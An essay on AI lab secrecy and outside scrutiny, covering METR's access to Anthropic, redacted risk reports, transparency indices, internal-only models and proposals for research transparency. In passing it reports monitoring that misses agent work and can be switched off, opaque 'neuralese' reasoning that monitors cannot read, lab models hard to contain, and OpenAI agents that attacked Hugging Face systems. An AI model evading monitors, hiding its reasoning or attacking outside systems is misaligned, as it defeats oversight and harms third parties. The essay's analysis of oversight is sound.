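If AI progress depends mainly on compute, a safety paper should reveal little of value, because a rival gains far more from a larger training run than from anything it reads. Publishing is riskier if progress depends mainly on ideas, since a paper on how to direct an AI could contain the idea someone else needs to build a more capable one.

InstructGPT is weaker evidence for the insight view than it first appears. People preferred it to GPT-3 even with less than a hundredth of the parameters, but they were judging how well it followed instructions, and RLHF mostly brought out abilities that the model already had from its expensive first stage of training. The method also needed scale to work. Christiano's first attempt with a language model, in 2017, wasn't promising enough to continue, and he later admitted that his more advanced methods needed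 models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. The paper's value to a reader therefore depended on how large a model the reader already had, so publishing it was much less of a concern with lone hackers than with Google.

The scale view also gives safety researchers a reason to build large models. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei said RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up" at OpenAI, because smaller models weren't smart enough for it. Another founder recalled that the safety team had done the scaling work partly because good forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously. Those forecasts were the scaling laws, which OpenAI then published where its competitors could read them. Christiano thought the best argument against OpenAI's safety researchers was that they had helped train large language models, and that RLHF mattered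 much less.

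## What secrecy does to outside checks on safety

A lab can publish a lot of safety research and still reveal little about whether its own models are safe. To judge that, outsiders need to know how fast the models are improving, how the lab trained them and how it monitors them. Much of this information would interest competitors too, so critics of secrecy argue that rules meant to protect ideas also hide risks.

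Most reasoning models, for example, think in ordinary text, which a monitor can read. A lab could instead let a model carry its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers, called "neuralese", which nobody can read directly. Whether a lab does this is an architectural secret that also matters a great deal to anyone trying to supervise the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether they used such designs, and all four said they did not. That answer was easy to give because it disclosed no discovery, whereas a company that had got neuralese to work would have revealed one by admitting it.

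### The dispute over evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators work inside it, with much the same access as employees. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described a letter, backed by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements.

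Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had since sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry ideas to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but an employee might hesitate to describe a problem to an evaluator in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who knows only one company has nothing to compare it with.

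According to Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms until they understood its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval of entire reports. It usually removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

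Two days after the story appeared, Anthropic announced that a team from METR now had employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The company still would not make everything public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

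METR therefore decided its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled much of the evidence. This arrangement works well if a company can remove secrets from a report without affecting the findings. But a person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

Reuters also pointed out that both companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. A company in that position wants to protect its compute multipliers and avoid embarrassing reports, and control over publication would help with both. Anthropic did let METR publish some unflattering conclusions, which suggests that trade secrets were a large part of its concern.

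### What METR learned from the private version

One of those conclusions came out on 20 October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low in July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

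Anthropic admitted in a public report that its monitoring missed some of its AI agents' work and that there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It omitted the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. This is sensible, since a model could otherwise learn how to evade its monitors. The omission is unrelated to competitors or to whether progress comes from ideas or compute.

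Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, so readers now know that the hidden evidence is unfavorable, even though they still can't see it.

Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed also differed. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly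 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate but sounded more reassuring than the private estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

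Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's larger assessment, published the same day, of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Both Anthropic's rivals and anyone trying to check METR's answer would want this information.

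METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It settled on about two and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Readers can check the public figures, but they can't tell how far the redacted evidence justified preferring two to 1.4.

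Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Competitors could learn something about Anthropic's plans from the split, but it would also be one of the simplest ways to test whether a company that often talks about safety puts substantial resources into it.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

The more evidence a lab hides, the more the public has to trust the people who saw it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of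 METR's staff, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest.

METR took no payment for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. One of them had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The criticism it published in October is some evidence that this pressure hasn't silenced it, though nobody outside METR knows what it chose to leave out.

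Other evaluators have different problems. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. A government evaluator would not need a lab's permission to come back, but it may have to please politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had started reporting informally to the White House at its request. Politics affects private evaluators too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described attacks on some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

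### Late reports and closed models

Most outsiders never get inside a lab, so they depend on what it publishes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they tested their models and whether outsiders, such as governments, took part. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promise. Google, which had earlier described the March release as experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

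The delay was probably due to haste rather than a wish to protect ideas, since a safety report reveals the same things to competitors whether Google publishes it on the day of release or five weeks later. Trade secrets might explain why the first report was so short, but not everything Google has held back, such as the paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses that DeepMind reportedly blocked.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led group of academics, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, but the researchers changed the questions and added companies between editions, so the fall exaggerates how much any one company reduced its disclosure. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and what happened once people used their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI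 and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a business can disclose a lot and still sell AI, although IBM is not racing to build the most capable model and has fewer secrets that OpenAI would want.

Closed models also make it hard for scientists to check one another's work. Someone who studies a model through an API can't see its weights, its training data or any hidden instructions the company has added. The company may also change the model without explaining how. If a second team repeats an experiment and gets a different result, it can't easily tell whether the first team made a mistake or the model has changed. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. Without the weights, researchers couldn't keep running Codex themselves. After they complained, OpenAI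 agreed to keep it available for research.

### Models that stay inside the lab

When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, anyone could still pay to use the model and test it. Outsiders can't test a model that a lab never releases, and they may not know it exists. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some were debating whether future models should stay in the lab permanently. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

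A model that a lab withholds from the public can still write the lab's code and help train its successor. Withholding a dangerous model is hard to fault, since people who worry about AI have often asked labs to do it, but safety reports published on release day and academic studies that rely on an API miss this internal use entirely. METR partly filled the gap in its November assessment by dating each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR knew the unreleased models' scores but, according to Brinsa, neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

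### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, had predicted much of this in its 2025 article *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the gap to grow once AI could do research, because a lab's leaders would fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down. The gap also matters more as research speeds up. If progress is twice as fast, nine months of secrecy hides as much progress as 18 months did before.

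His main worry was that a few dozen people would have to decide under pressure whether the AI was trustworthy, with strong reasons to believe it was. He thought they would probably get it wrong. If they got it right, they would have a machine that could help them take over the government, and he no longer trusted even well-meaning people with that.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because, like Bostrom, he thought openness would lead to a close race in which somebody would cut corners. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a lab announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spying, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project had hidden the atomic bomb from Congress but not from Stalin.

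The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a more general argument in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He thought secrecy weakens the institutions that rely on it, because outsiders can't correct their mistakes and insiders can use their control of information to protect themselves. He thought secrecy might help for a while, but that open societies would build better technology in the end. The Manhattan Project seems to count against his argument, since it was secret and it worked, but it lasted only a few years and took its scientists from universities where research was open. MIRI's abandoned research programme fits his argument better, though it might have failed even if MIRI had published the work.

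The arithmetic that Conjecture used to defend secrecy can also support openness. Suppose a lab writes an argument that its model is safe, the argument has a fatal flaw, and each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing it. With n readers, the chance that somebody notices is

1 − 0.99^n

If each reader independently has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 26% with 30 readers and over 99.9% with 1,000. The chance of a leak would also be 26% if each of 30 people had a 1% chance of leaking a secret. In practice, 30 colleagues who hold the same assumptions, and perhaps own stock in the company, are likely to miss the same flaw, so adding outsiders improves the chance of catching it by more than this calculation implies.

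### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed much more openness in Plan A, its plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. Anyone could see what an AI researcher can see, such as training code, designs and scaling curves, and run any experiment a researcher could run. The weights would stay locked away, even from researchers, and customers' data would remain private. If one country disliked something the other was doing, they could discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

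In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains why the idea appealed to her after months of preparing the Frontier Risk Report. METR had to show in advance that each question it asked was closely connected to misalignment. It could ask about neuralese, because people already worried about it, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever seemed strange. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss the material, and when they could finally talk to others, new considerations came up at once.

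Total transparency would remove these obstacles. It would also make rules easier to enforce, because researchers at competing companies could see when someone was breaking the spirit of a rule, and they have the expertise and motive to complain. Cotra thought transparency would make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into an AI that a government or army depended on.

She did not expect it to happen, because governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She thought a more limited system based on outside auditing was more likely, and said building one was her job.

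The usual objection to proposals like these is that a competitor who reads a lab's scaling curves learns which lines of research are working and can drop the others. Kokotajlo answered that foreign governments would mostly know already, and that an argument about why a model is safe does little to help anyone build one faster. This is a fair defence of the policy he recommended in 2025, under which the public would learn what the latest models could do and scientists could criticise the lab's safety case, but a much weaker defence of publishing training code. Plan A would need its treaty to stop rivals from exploiting what they read, and a lab that adopted total transparency alone would be helping its competitors.

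Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions, which is closer to Kokotajlo's policy. Voters don't need a training recipe to decide whether a company should be running a model it can't control. But Cotra's experience suggests that nobody can predict which technical details will matter for safety, and a lab asked to choose will tend to leave out the valuable ones.

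### Middle courses

Several arrangements reveal more than a closed lab does and less than Plan A would.

| Arrangement | Who learns something | What they learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidential access for evaluators** | A few people | Internal results, measurements and explanations from staff | Most of the evidence, from everyone else |
| **Test results without methods** | Everyone, including rivals | What a model can do and how fast models are improving | How the lab achieved it |
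| **Monitored use of internal models** | Thousands of outside researchers | How the models behave | Weights and training recipe |
| **Published safety case** | Everyone, including rivals | Why the lab thinks a model is safe | Whatever the lab leaves out |
| **Total research transparency** | Everyone, including rivals | Code, designs and experiments | Weights and customers' data |

Confidential access reveals the least to rivals and lets evaluators see things no company would publish. Its value to everyone else depends on what the evaluators may say about the parts they have to leave out. METR (2026) had tried this in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and judged whether the cuts were reasonable. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important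 to its conclusions except where it said so, which lets readers know where the important gaps are, though not what they contain.

Statements of this kind don't cover everything. In August METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand records of the agents' actions. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions beyond the exclusions they marked. But they had also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Those changes may well have improved the report, but readers can't see them as they can a blacked-out paragraph.

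Monitored use of internal models would let outsiders test how the models behave. Kokotajlo wanted companies to give at least ten thousand researchers access to every model still in internal use. This would be the most direct remedy for the problem Axios described, and it would not reveal the training method. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning because competitors could have trained their own models to imitate it, and at least one of ten thousand researchers would probably be willing to sell what they saw. A lab that thinks its model is dangerous also has a good reason not to let so many people use it.

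Publishing test results, which Christiano favoured in 2023, is cheaper and reaches everyone. Kokotajlo suggested that once a model reached a certain score, its developer should keep a public list of its best internal results. Governments would learn from such a list about a dangerous capability before anyone could buy it, but they wouldn't learn whether the lab could control the model.

Even a bare score can show rivals that an approach is worth the money, as GPT-3's results did in 2020. This is a serious risk on the scale view, because a rival with enough compute can respond by spending more, whereas on the insight view the rival would still have to find the idea. The risk was probably greater in 2020 than it is now, when the leading labs spend billions of dollars a quarter and watch one another constantly.
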